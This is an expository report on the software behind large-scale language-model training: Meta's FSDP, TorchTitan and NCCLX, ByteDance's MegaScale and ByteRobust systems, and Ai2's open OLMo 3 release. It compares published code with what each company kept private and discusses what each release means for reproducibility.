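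Meta mostly added convenience, since a PyTorch user could turn on FSDP with a few lines of code and no extra library. According to PyTorch (2022), FSDP could train models about four times larger than plain data parallelism could on the same servers, or 20 times larger if it also recomputed activations and moved some of them off the GPU. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2023), the Meta team behind FSDP, complained that large-model training was still confined to "a small group of advanced users and industry leaders".

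FSDP alone is not enough for large clusters, because the all-gathers take longer with every GPU added. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented *TorchTitan*, a framework that combines FSDP with other kinds of parallelism. They found FSDP often sufficient up to about 512 GPUs. Beyond that they added tensor parallelism within each server, and past roughly 4,000 GPUs they added pipeline parallelism. TorchTitan also offers context parallelism, which splits one long text across GPUs. With it, eight H100s could train an 8-billion-parameter model on sequences of 262,144 tokens.

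Developers used to have to rewrite the model for each combination of these methods. TorchTitan separates the model's description from the code that divides it and from the training loop. It connects them with DTensor, a data type that stores a slice of a matrix along with the full matrix's shape and how it is split across GPUs. A developer writes the model as if for one GPU and chooses the split in a settings file. DTensor's record of the layout also lets a run save a checkpoint under one layout and reload it under another.

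Liang and colleagues tested TorchTitan on the Llama 3.1 models, using up to 512 H100s. On the 405-billion-parameter version, their best setup processed 130 tokens per second per GPU, 30 per cent more than it did without the interleaved pipeline that Nvidia published in 2021. At that speed, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 32 million GPU-hours. Meta trained the model in 30.84 million GPU-hours with code it has not published. The public code therefore seems to run at a similar speed to Meta's private code, though the comparison is rough because the TorchTitan test used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work, lower-powered H100s, and a small fraction of the 16,000 GPUs that Meta used.

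Those 512 GPUs would also take seven years to finish the job. On 16,000 GPUs, it would take about twelve weeks if each GPU ran at the same speed.

TorchTitan is more useful to researchers doing smaller runs. Its settings and logs make experiments easy to compare, and a PyTorch engineer has used it to repeat part of OLMo 3's training. But the Llama 3.1 tests, like Nvidia's benchmarks, cannot show how good the model is, because they used public web text rather than Llama's private training data.

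### What breaks near 100,000 GPUs

In October 2025, Meta released NCCLX, a modified version of Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, for a scale that almost nobody else had reached. Meta used it to train Llama 4. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains what went wrong with NCCL.

Before training can start, all the GPUs must be connected and set up to communicate, and some of this work grows with the square of their number. Setup takes tens of seconds with fewer than 1,000 GPUs, but with 96,000 it took NCCL more than four minutes, a serious loss when hardware faults keep forcing restarts. Beyond about 64,000 processes, so many tried to connect at once that the operating system silently dropped some of the connections. NCCLX retries dropped connections after increasing delays, replaces the slowest algorithms and reuses information between groups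 of GPUs. With these changes, setup is up to 11 times faster than with NCCL.

NCCL also used a lot of GPU memory. A GPU in a large run belongs to more than ten groups, one or more for each kind of parallelism, and NCCL reserved separate buffers for each group in advance. In early Llama 4 experiments, these buffers took up about 10 gigabytes, an eighth of an H100's memory. NCCLX reserves memory only when a group first uses it, which nearly halved the total.

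Meta's cluster spanned several buildings, and a message between buildings took 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. NCCL copies outgoing data into a buffer, sends it in small chunks, and copies it out of another buffer at the far end. The copying occupies processing units that the model needs, and small chunks leave a long connection idle much of the time. Meta wrote a new transport layer, CTran, that lets the network card read directly from the model's memory and send everything at once. This flooded the network switches, so the engineers capped the data in transit, with a higher cap for distant GPUs than for near ones.

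FSDP makes a large run fragile because each GPU holds a slice of the model that the others need, so one failure stops them all. Meta therefore divided the cluster into groups of about 4,000 GPUs, each group with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group drops out until it is repaired, and the other groups keep training. This makes a run harder to repeat exactly, because the batch shrinks whenever a group is missing.

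Si and colleagues report that NCCLX shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12 per cent. It also cut the time to generate each token by 15 to 80 per cent when one of the models ran across several servers. They give many of their other measurements only as ratios, so outsiders cannot compare those results with the absolute speeds of their own systems.

### What Meta released and what it kept

Meta published NCCLX and CTran, along with torchcomms, a new interface through which PyTorch programs can call them or other communication libraries. According to PyTorch's *torchcomms* announcement, all of Meta's generative AI services ran on NCCLX at the time. A company building a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could save months by using this production code.

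The release lacked some things such a company would want. The fault-tolerant backend, which lets training continue after a failure, was still to come. The announcement also did not include the scheduler that places communicating GPUs close together, or a tool that Si and colleagues describe for simulating a run without GPUs. Meta's engineers used that tool, which imitates 96,000 GPUs on 3,072 ordinary servers, to find the dropped connections. Meta also did not release Llama 4's training data or the program that trained the model.

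NCCLX is therefore of little use for checking published results. It can't be used to test whether Llama 4 is as good as Meta claimed, and few academics will ever run a job on 96,000 GPUs. Its release is much closer to a pure transfer of engineering knowledge than TorchTitan's is. Some of that knowledge is available from the paper alone. An engineer who reads that connections fail beyond 64,000 processes can fix the problem in an afternoon, but writing and debugging a replacement for CTran would take far longer.

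### What a chip buyer gains

In the torchcomms announcement, Meta is unusually open about one motive, making its tools the standard. It plans to move all of PyTorch's distributed training onto torchcomms and retire the old interface. By summer 2026, PyTorch 2.13 had added support for torchcomms. If outside researchers build on the same foundations as Meta's engineers, Meta can adopt their methods without rewriting them. Chip companies also have a reason to add PyTorch support themselves.

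Another benefit is shared maintenance. According to the NCCLX paper, Meta told Nvidia's engineers how it had saved memory by delaying connections, and the two companies contributed a similar feature to NCCL itself. When Nvidia takes over an improvement, Meta no longer has to maintain it alone. By the time of the paper, Nvidia had also added direct transfers without copying. These were about as fast as Meta's in tests, but Meta still could not use them in production because they worked badly with PyTorch's memory management. Outside users also help. For example, IBM evaluated TorchTitan as a production platform and gave Meta's team feedback.

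Hiring may also be a motive, as it may be for Nvidia, but there is again little evidence for it. An engineer who already knows PyTorch can start useful work at Meta sooner than one who has to learn a private system. But the torchcomms announcement does not mention recruitment, and rivals can hire Meta's engineers just as easily.

The evidence for bargaining power over chip vendors is stronger. A customer whose software runs only on Nvidia's GPUs has to accept Nvidia's prices. Torchcomms launched with support for both Nvidia's and AMD's communication libraries, and its stated goals include training one model on chips from several vendors at once. Any chip company can write its own add-on without changing PyTorch. Meta designs chips too, and *HCCL* (2026) describes a communication library for them. *TorchTPU* (2026) presents a way to run PyTorch natively on Google's TPUs.

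Each of these makes a threat to buy elsewhere more believable, though they do not show that Meta has obtained lower prices. NCCLX itself is built on Nvidia's library and makes Nvidia's chips more useful at very large scale. Meta seems to want the best performance from its current chips and the freedom to choose others later.

### The PyTorch Foundation

A standard controlled by one company makes its competitors nervous. In 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, with AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia on the governing board alongside Meta. The foundation began accepting other projects in April 2025. PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*, an update from summer 2026, lists six:

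- PyTorch
- DeepSpeed, from Microsoft
- vLLM, an inference engine that began at the University of California, Berkeley
- Ray, which distributes work across many machines and also began at Berkeley
- Helion, a language for writing kernels
- Safetensors, a file format for weights

A neutral owner makes it safer for rivals to contribute, because no single company can take the project private or change its terms to suit itself. According to the update, Google is helping to make Helion work on TPUs, and DeepSpeed now supports Intel's GPUs through PyTorch instead of a separate Intel package. Microsoft gave DeepSpeed to the foundation and has used Ray, a foundation project written by others, in building MAI-Thinking-1. Nvidia has also used Ray in building Nemotron 3 Ultra.

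Meta still influences PyTorch, even though PyTorch has a neutral owner. Torchcomms is in a repository under Meta's name, and the announcement credits current and former Meta employees with the work. Other companies can contribute to PyTorch or copy it, but Meta wrote the plan for replacing PyTorch's communication layer.

### Open code during a closed year

In 2026 Meta treated code and weights separately. In April it launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes as Meta's first AI model without open weights. LeMagIT's *Muse Spark* reports that Meta would not disclose the model's size or architecture. Work on the public training code continued. PyTorch's *Distributed*, a log of development notes, records a new GPU memory-saving method for TorchTitan in June and two redesigns in August of how TorchTitan divides models.

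Meta has since widened access to its weights again. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that on 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. It kept its newer and more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening the most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

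The licences differ as well. A business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The licences for PyTorch and TorchTitan have no such limit, so a rival may use them to train and sell a competing model. Meta evidently sees more commercial risk in giving away a finished model than in giving away the tools to make one.

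That may be because the tools leave out the most valuable part. Meta says it rebuilt its pretraining methods for Muse Spark, changing the architecture, optimization and data selection, and can now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Nobody outside Meta can verify this. If it is roughly right, the methods Meta kept private saved far more computing power than NCCLX, which shortened each training step by 12 per cent. But a company would still have needed reliable communication code to use those methods on a large cluster.

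## MegaScale: ByteDance's published design and unpublished system

Labs rarely publish measurements of how much their private training software improves on public code. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, did so in 2024. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes a system that the company's engineers built on top of Megatron-LM, and compares its speed with that of the public version. The paper explains the design in detail, but ByteDance has released only parts of the code.

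### A quarter fewer GPU-hours

MegaScale trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs at 55.2 per cent MFU. Megatron-LM reached 41.2 per cent with the same number of GPUs and the same batch size, so MegaScale was 1.34 times as fast. At these speeds, training on 300 billion tokens takes 1.75 days instead of 2.37, which reduces GPU-hours by about a quarter, from about 699,000 to 516,000. A developer using Megatron-LM would have needed roughly 4,200 more GPUs to match MegaScale's speed, even if the larger cluster lost no efficiency.

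Free code gave ByteDance about three-quarters of the speed it eventually reached. The private code increased speed more on larger clusters. With the batch size fixed, MegaScale was 1.21 times as fast as the free code on 3,072 GPUs and 1.34 times as fast on 12,288.

ByteDance made these measurements itself, using a version of Megatron-LM it had chosen some months earlier for its stability. Outsiders cannot repeat them without MegaScale's code.

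### Where the gain came from

Jiang and colleagues also added their changes to Megatron-LM one at a time, on 256 GPUs.

| Change | MFU afterwards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM as downloaded | 47.7% | |
| Attention and perceptron side by side | 52.3% | 4.6 |
| Sliding-window attention | 53.3% | 1.0 |
| Overlapping communication in tensor parallelism | 55.5% | 2.2 |
| Overlapping communication in pipeline parallelism | 58.0% | 2.5 |
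| Overlapping communication in data parallelism | 59.5% | 1.5 |
| Faster kernels | 61.2% | 1.7 |
| Data loading and other fixes | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| LAMB optimizer with a batch three times as large | 65.3% | 3.0 |

The largest single gain came from changing the model. In a standard transformer layer, the perceptron (MLP) needs the output of the attention block before it can start. With LN for normalization, the layer computes

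y = x + MLP(LN(x + Attention(LN(x))))

MegaScale gives both blocks the same input and adds their results:

y = x + MLP(LN(x)) + Attention(LN(x))

The GPUs can then work on the two blocks in parallel. Sliding-window attention relates each token only to those within a fixed distance, so the computation for s tokens and a window of w grows with s × w instead of s². The LAMB optimizer allows larger batches, which reduce idle time in a pipeline. Under the usual bubble formula, a batch four times as large cuts the idle share by 75 per cent, but Jiang and colleagues claim a reduction of 87.5 per cent.

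These changes to the model and optimizer account for 8.6 of the 17.6 points. A developer who wanted to train a standard model could not use all of them, and each could make the model worse. ByteDance checked for this on a 13-billion-parameter model. The two changes to the model left the training error about the same after more than 100 billion tokens, and LAMB with four times the batch size matched Adam after about 250 billion. ByteDance did not report the same checks at 175 billion parameters.

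The comparison on 12,288 GPUs is somewhat cleaner than the table's because both systems used the same batch size. On 256 GPUs, the larger batch alone raised Megatron-LM's MFU to 53.0 per cent. The two changes to the model made training about 12 per cent faster on 256 GPUs. If they did the same on 12,288, the remaining speed-up was about 1.2 times, and ByteDance's software alone would have saved about a sixth of the GPU-hours. This split is rough because running the two blocks in parallel also gives the GPUs more computation to do while data is in transit.

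Most of the software's gain came from that kind of overlap. In data parallelism, MegaScale fetches the first slice of parameters while the servers are still loading the next batch of text. In pipeline parallelism, it separates sending from receiving, which Megatron-LM often paired, so a slow transfer in one direction no longer delays the other. In tensor parallelism, it cuts a large matrix multiplication into chunks and transfers data for one chunk while the GPU computes another.

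The kernel work was more ordinary. ByteDance adopted the already public FlashAttention-2 and merged the small steps of normalization and GeLU into single kernels. It also changed data loading. The eight GPUs in a server shared the work of each layer, so they all needed the same text, but each ran its own loader and competed for the disk. ByteDance replaced these with one loader per server, which reads the text once into shared memory.

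The table does not show the effect of network tuning because ByteDance used it for both systems. Its engineers arranged cables and switches so that fewer data streams collided on the same link, and wrote their own method for slowing traffic when links were congested. A company running Megatron-LM on a less carefully built network would probably have done worse than ByteDance's baseline, so the table may understate the advantage of the whole private system.

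### Keeping 10,000 GPUs running

MFU does not measure the time a cluster is down. One ByteDance production run on more than 10,000 GPUs restarted over 100 times in several weeks.

Restarting was slow at first. With Megatron-LM, 2,048 GPUs took about 1,047 seconds to set up their communication groups, so a hundred start-ups would waste 29 hours. ByteDance traced the delay to PyTorch, where processes reported to a shared store that handled one request at a time. Replacing the store with the database Redis cut the time to 361 seconds. Each process also waited for all the others after setting up each group. The engineers removed most of these waits by changing the order in which groups formed, which cut the start-up time to under 5 seconds on 2,048 GPUs and under 30 seconds on more than 10,000.

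To catch failures, each server sends a central program regular "heartbeat" messages with its status, error logs and network traffic. If a server reports an error or stops sending messages, the program suspends training and has every server test itself. The tests check the links between network cards, memory and GPUs, then data exchange among the server's own GPUs, and finally data exchange with neighbouring servers on the same switch. The program replaces any server that fails and resumes training from the latest checkpoint.

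Checkpoints have to be frequent, but saving them must not hold up training. MegaScale's GPUs copy their state into the server's main memory in a few seconds, then resume training while a background process moves the copy to slower shared storage. During recovery, one GPU in each group reads the data the group has in common and passes it to the rest.

According to Jiang and colleagues, this system found and fixed more than 90 per cent of faults without human help. Detection and testing took under 10 minutes on average, the run caught up with its earlier progress within 15 minutes, and over 90 per cent of the total time was spent on productive training.

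The other faults were harder to diagnose. In one case, MFU fell gradually during a run although no machine was getting slower. Using timing records, the engineers found that some GPUs were reaching the last exchange of each step later than others, and that the late GPUs were not always the same ones. They eventually attributed the decline to stray pieces of code such as Python's garbage collection, which frees unused memory at irregular moments. With thousands of GPUs pausing at different times, each step had to wait for whichever had paused last.

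*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a later system that automates more of this. MegaScale could detect an unusual drop in network traffic, but a person then had to find the machine responsible. When a job hangs, ByteRobust records which line of code every process has reached. Healthy processes mostly match, so it looks for the group of servers shared by the processes that don't, and removes the whole group. In a 9,600-GPU job this can mean removing eight servers to get rid of one or two bad ones, which wastes less capacity than leaving thousands of GPUs idle during a longer search.

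A few faulty GPUs produce wrong numbers without crashing. To find them, ByteRobust reruns a shortened version of the job on small groups of servers, then regroups the servers and runs it again. For example, with 24 servers, if the group containing servers 12 to 15 fails the first time and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails the second time, server 13 is at fault. Only 1.23 per cent of failures in ByteDance's largest jobs needed this procedure, while trying again fixed 22.7 per cent.

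ByteRobust kept a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs productive for up to 97 per cent of the time. In a run of that size, each percentage point is about 200,000 GPU-hours, so reliability software can save as much GPU time as faster kernels.

### What a reader could rebuild

An experienced engineer could copy several of these improvements from the papers alone. The start-up fix, the single data loader and the rearranged transformer layer are simple once someone has described them. The order of the server tests is also useful, although ByteDance ran some of them with an internal tool.

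Other parts would take much longer. Wan and colleagues count about 40,000 lines of code in ByteRobust, which depends on ByteDance's internal scheduler and metadata system. Jiang and colleagues name the two existing methods they combined to control network congestion, but do not give the resulting algorithm. Even with the algorithm, a company that rents its GPUs could not rewire the network.

The papers are also no substitute for the tuning that engineers do during a run. Wan and colleagues followed two production runs that began with a basic version of the training code, which engineers kept improving during training. MFU rose by a factor of 1.25 in the dense model and 1.58 in the MoE model. Much of that work was specific to one model on one cluster, so another company would have to repeat it even with ByteDance's code.

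None of this helps anyone check a ByteDance model. The MegaScale paper does not name the model trained in its long production run, and it shows the training error on a normalized scale. The paper adds to engineering knowledge but does very little for reproducibility.

### A larger gap for MoE models

ByteDance measured the gap again after moving to MoE models. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance's system trained a 352-billion-parameter model on 1,440 H800s 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM. Training on a trillion tokens would take 8.22 days instead of 15.50, saving about 250,000 GPU-hours, or 47 per cent.

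Much of this came from a different way of dividing each layer. Suppose n GPUs share a layer and process b sequences of s tokens, with h numbers per token. Under tensor parallelism, the attention block and the experts each have to exchange

2bsh(n − 1)/n

numbers in the forward pass. For attention, Jin and colleagues instead split the text among the GPUs, a method called sequence parallelism, which multiplies this amount by (2 + 2/m)/n. Here m is the number of query heads that share each key-value head in the attention block. For the experts they used expert parallelism, which multiplies it by k/n, where k is the number of experts that process each token. With eight GPUs, m = 4 and k = 3, as in their model, attention needs 31 per cent of the original traffic and the experts need 37.5 per cent.

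In return, every GPU must hold all the attention weights. This raised memory use by only 1.2 to 5.4 per cent, because experts take up most of an MoE model. In single-server tests of six models, the new layout alone raised MFU by 15 to 33 per cent. Kernels that start computing as soon as each piece of data arrives shortened training steps by another 7 to 13 per cent.

The figure of 1.88 probably overstates the advantage ByteDance's private code has today. Jin and colleagues say they chose the best settings for both systems, but their Megatron-LM run used tensor parallelism within each server, and its MFU works out at only about 18 per cent on 240 GPUs. Megatron Core's MFU of 32 per cent for Qwen3-235B in March 2026 is close to MegaScale-MoE's 32.5 per cent on 240 H800s. The models and chips differ, and Nvidia's benchmark kept the experts evenly loaded, so the similar figures do not prove that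 the gap has closed.

The open code has improved, though. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes a version of FSDP that fetches the weights for the next part of the model while the GPUs compute the current one. It also shards each expert only among the GPUs that would otherwise hold copies of it, so fewer GPUs have to communicate. A private lead in training software seems to last a year or two unless the lab keeps adding to it.

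### What ByteDance released

Jiang and colleagues promised to publish components "that can benefit the community" and linked to a repository for a framework called veScale. An early timetable in the repository scheduled parallelism examples, a fast checkpointing system, pipeline parallelism, a monitor for GPU events and "supporting components for large-scale training" for the end of July 2024 or earlier. The project's log records the examples and checkpointing in May, and pipeline parallelism with a timeline tool in July. It does not list the heartbeat system or the server tests.

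ByteDance has since moved that code to a "legacy" folder and begun a new version. The repository now describes veScale as an internal library of which it "open-sources a small piece". *veScale* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) explains the new design, which uses PyTorch's DTensor and, like TorchTitan, separates the model from the plan for splitting it across GPUs. The library also keeps random numbers consistent with those of a single GPU, however the plan divides the work. This helps reproduction because a researcher with fewer GPUs can change the layout without changing the random numbers.

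Volcengine's *veScale* documentation presents ease of use as the main selling point. Volcengine is ByteDance's cloud service, so ByteDance has some of the same commercial reasons as Google to give away a convenient framework. The company's research division, ByteDance Seed (2025), later released VeOmni, a framework for models that handle images, audio and video as well as text.

The release with the most obvious influence is verl, a framework for reinforcement learning. This training needs both an inference engine and a training framework, which usually split the model's weights among GPUs in different ways. Verl coordinates the two and moves the weights from one layout to the other. It works with public components, including FSDP, Megatron-LM and vLLM, and small groups can use it on a single server. In 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a reinforcement learning method called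 DAPO with its data and its verl-based code, which let outsiders rerun the work. vLLM's *Vime* (2026), another reinforcement learning framework, credits verl among the projects its developers consulted.

ByteDance has also published its ByteCheckpoint library and Flux, a set of kernels that overlap communication with computation. Outsiders can therefore download some of the techniques behind MegaScale separately, but the complete system that joins them, the scheduler and the network settings remain private. Neither the MegaScale-MoE paper nor the ByteRobust paper announces a code release. ByteDance mainly released tools that work at small scale and withheld most of what only a company with thousands of GPUs would need, which is nearly the opposite of Meta's choice with NCCLX.

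### Why some labs publish less

Most labs do not even publish a paper like MegaScale. Jiang and colleagues complained in their 2024 paper that technical reports mainly compared model performance and left out the infrastructure behind the models.

Some of the reasons are practical. According to the early veScale timetable, engineers were still rewriting internal components to meet open-source standards. DeepSeek at first held back its inference engine partly because the engine depended on internal tools. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld details of the hardware, computing power and training method from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. Anthropic also cited safety. In a 2023 statement of its views, it said it generally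 did not publish work on capabilities, including research on making language models more efficient, because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

ByteDance's measurements make the competitive reason easy to believe, since few companies would want to save a rival a quarter of its GPU-hours. They offer weaker support for the safety reason. Without MegaScale, a rival with the same chips and a similar model would have needed about a third more time, or about a third more chips to finish on the same day. That delay would matter to a company short of chips, but one with plenty could use more of them, or hire engineers to improve Megatron-LM as ByteDance did.

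## OLMo 3: what released code adds to reproducibility

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has no chips or cloud service to sell, and its release of OLMo 3 includes most of what Meta and ByteDance kept private. If released code helps people check results, the effect should be easiest to see with OLMo 3.

### The release

OLMo 3 is a family of dense models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. After a shorter stage on long documents, Ai2 fine-tuned them into chat and reasoning models. In its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 argued that people can't tell from a finished model how it was produced, and that they need access to every stage to adapt or study it properly.

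Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list what they published:

- the finished weights, and intermediate checkpoints from every stage
- the training text, the larger pools of cleaned text behind it, and small samples for cheap experiments
- the data-processing code, with the recipe for each dataset
- OLMo-core, the training framework, and Open Instruct, the code for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
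- the evaluation code and the training logs

OLMo-core is a fairly conventional framework built on PyTorch. Training used 64 copies of the 7B model, each sharded across eight H100s, at 43 per cent MFU, and 16 copies of the 32B model, each across 64 GPUs, at 41 per cent. Both figures are good, but the unusual parts of the release are its data and records.

### From web pages to a training mix

Ai2 has published its data work since the first OLMo. *Dolma* (2024) presented a corpus of three trillion tokens and the tools used to build it. The OLMo 3 pipeline is larger, and its web text comes from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web.

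| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages | 252.6 billion |
| Filters for spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.7 billion |
| Deleting exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Deleting near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Deleting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |

The filtering cost about $11,300 in computer rental, so a university could afford to repeat it. The rules on document length removed 40 per cent of the pages by themselves.

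Finding near-copies is harder because nobody can compare every pair among 12.8 billion documents. Ai2 used a method called MinHash, which breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity s of two documents is the number of distinct runs they share, divided by the number that appear in either. A random function gives each run a number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s. Ai2 used 286 such functions in 26 groups of 11, and flagged two documents if all 11 numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of that is

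P = 1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶

which is about 90 per cent for s = 0.8 but only 9 per cent for s = 0.6. The program then checked the flagged documents more carefully and kept the most recent version.

Ai2 removed near-duplicates separately within each of 32 portions of the collection, so near-copies in different portions could survive. Someone trying to rebuild the dataset knowing only that Ai2 "removed near-duplicates" would end up with a different one. Details like this are a good reason to publish data-processing code as well as a description of it.

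Next, Ai2 sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. A classifier scored quality by comparing each document with examples that included chatbot conversations and simple explanations from Reddit. Anyone who disagrees with this standard of quality can replace the classifier and see what changes.

To choose the proportions, Ai2 trained many models of only 30 million parameters on different mixes. It fitted a formula that predicts each test result from the mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. This gave a target for each topic. If a topic has X tokens and the target is Z, Ai2 chose a curve f, where f(x) is the number of times to repeat text at quality percentile x, such that

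∫₀¹ f(x) dx = Z / X

OLMo 3's data mix leaves out the worst 40 per cent of the text and repeats the best text at most seven times. For example, if a topic has 100 billion tokens and the target is 150 billion, the 60 billion tokens that remain after the cut have to appear 2.5 times on average. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, this worked better than keeping only the top half, third or tenth of the text. The final mix is 76 per cent web pages and 14 per cent academic PDFs, and the rest is mostly code and mathematics.

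Hugging Face and Nvidia publish tools for the same work. Hugging Face's DataTrove offers similar filters and MinHash deduplication, and Nvidia's NeMo Curator runs many of these steps on GPUs. When Hugging Face built its FineWeb dataset, it found that deduplicating each Common Crawl snapshot separately gave better models than deduplicating them all together. Ai2 deduplicated everything and then put back extra copies of the best documents. The three organisations also build on each other's data. Ai2 took mathematics and code from Hugging Face's collections. It also tested five kinds of machine-written text from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC but used only one, because the other four did worse than ordinary web text.

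Before midtraining, Ai2 searched the data for benchmark questions with a tool called decon, which samples short runs of words at regular intervals, looks for them in the benchmarks, and examines the surrounding text wherever it finds a match. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test or validation sets in existing public datasets, with much of the contamination in Nemotron and an older collection called Flan. Someone with only a model's weights could suspect this kind of leak but would struggle to prove it. Removing the contamination substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model did better afterward, although the whole benchmark had been in the data.

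### What it means to repeat a run

People use "reproduction" for several different jobs, and each needs different parts of a release.

| Aim | What it needs | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code | Exact code version, data in its original order, settings, random seeds, logs, similar hardware | The published materials do produce the published model |
| Reach the same result with other code | Data, model design, settings, logs | The result does not depend on a quirk of one framework |
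| Test a changed recipe | A checkpoint or small data sample, settings, training and evaluation code | Whether a particular choice matters |

Someone rerunning the same code can repeat its bugs without noticing them. Repeating the training in a second framework is a stronger check, and the original code then serves mainly as a precise description to consult when the results disagree.

Ai2 itself recreated two datasets that other teams had made. One of them, SwallowMath, consists of web mathematics rewritten by a Llama model, and Llama's licence would have restricted how Ai2 could use it. Ai2 applied the published prompt to the same kind of source text using Qwen3 instead. In short tests, Ai2's version raised scores on the MATH benchmark by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. The same approach worked less well for SwallowCode, a collection of rewritten programs. With 5 billion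 tokens of data, Ai2's version raised a coding score by 5.0 points, about half the original's gain of 10.3.

Marin, an open project at Stanford, has tried to repeat Ai2's training. Hall's *Olmo 7B Replication* describes a partial replication that used the tokenizer and data of an earlier OLMo 7B but a different framework and normalization method. If its training curve differs from the original's, either change could be the cause.

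Marin also tests single changes on a small scale and publishes its conclusions. One test in its *Selected Experiment Reports* repeated Ai2's comparison between MoE and dense models. The MoE model learned better than a dense one of similar size despite having lower MFU. In another test, 8-bit integer arithmetic made training much faster on suitable hardware but might not shorten the time needed to reach a given loss.

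Such comparisons are only useful if everything else stays the same. Modalities, an open PyTorch framework developed mainly by German researchers, is meant to ensure this by putting the whole experiment, including the model, data and parallel layout, in one configuration file. Researchers can publish the file with their results, and others can change one line of it.

### The TorchTitan repeat

In September 2026, Ruisi Zhang reported in PyTorch's development log that a TorchTitan run had reproduced 23 per cent of OLMo 3's pretraining loss curve. A loss curve shows how a model's prediction error falls as it reads more text. The run took four days on 512 H100s, or about 49,000 GPU-hours. Zhang also tested the model on other tasks during training and took the scores as further evidence that TorchTitan can train capable models.

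The speed suggests the 7B model. OLMo-core trained that model at 7,700 tokens per second on each H100, so 512 H100s would process 23 per cent of its 5.93 trillion tokens in 4.0 days. The 32B model trained at 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, so the same share of its training would have taken about two weeks on 512 GPUs.

A different framework has to copy many choices correctly to follow Ai2's curve. Each step of the 7B run used 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose for 2,000 steps and then declined slowly. Three of every four layers use sliding-window attention over 4,096 tokens. Training also adds a small penalty on extreme outputs, limits the size of the gradient, and exempts one group of parameters from the usual shrinking of weights. A mistake in any of these could shift the curve, and the shift could appear anywhere in the roughly 325,000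 steps that make up 23 per cent of the run.

How close two loss curves must be to count as a match depends on how much loss normally varies between runs. When engineers training AuroraGPT, a 2-billion-parameter model, moved from an older framework based on Megatron and DeepSpeed to TorchTitan, the losses after the same number of tokens differed by about 0.02. The engineers attributed this difference to normal variation between runs.

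Completing OLMo 3's pretraining at Zhang's speed would have taken more than 17 days and about 214,000 GPU-hours. Zhang describes the repeat as the first step towards a "model factory" in which AI agents use TorchTitan to test research ideas at increasing scale. That project needs a framework that trains models correctly, and the early part of the curve may be enough to show that TorchTitan does.

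The partial training run is not enough to confirm Ai2's benchmark results. At the point where it stopped, the learning rate in Ai2's schedule for the 7B model was still about 84 per cent of its peak. The long decline in learning rate after that point, midtraining and the long-document stage all have a large effect on the final model.

Still, Zhang, an engineer outside Ai2, used separate code to follow roughly the first quarter of a trillion-token run. Zhang could do without OLMo-core more easily than any other item in the release, but the text, the settings and Ai2's curve were essential.

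The repeat also tested TorchTitan at least as much as it tested OLMo 3. Framework developers rarely have known results to check their own against, and Ai2's logs provide them. Materials that Ai2 published for reproducibility have therefore helped PyTorch's engineers improve training software that anyone can use, including companies with far more GPUs than Ai2.

### Why the same code gives different results

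Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, can store only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. If a program adds 1 to 256, the result rounds back to 256, so doing this twice still gives 256. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Frameworks usually do long sums in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the rounding errors far smaller but does not remove them.

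The order of additions can change even when one machine runs the same program twice. In some kernels, each group of GPU threads adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the groups do not always finish in the same order. A different type of GPU or a new version of a library may also change the order by splitting a matrix multiplication into pieces of a different size.

The parallel layout also affects the result. Ai2's 32B run processed 1,024 sequences per step on 1,024 GPUs, one on each. A researcher with 512 GPUs would have to process two on each and combine their gradients before the all-reduce, which changes the order of the sums. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but each update builds on the one before, so after many steps the two runs have different weights.

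Deterministic kernels always add numbers in the same order. PyTorch has a setting that selects them where they exist and stops the program with an error where an operation has no deterministic version. They are often slower, because threads have to wait for one another, and some need more memory. If they slowed the 7B run by 10 per cent, pretraining would take about 21,000 more GPU-hours. They guarantee identical results only on the same hardware, with the same software and layout.

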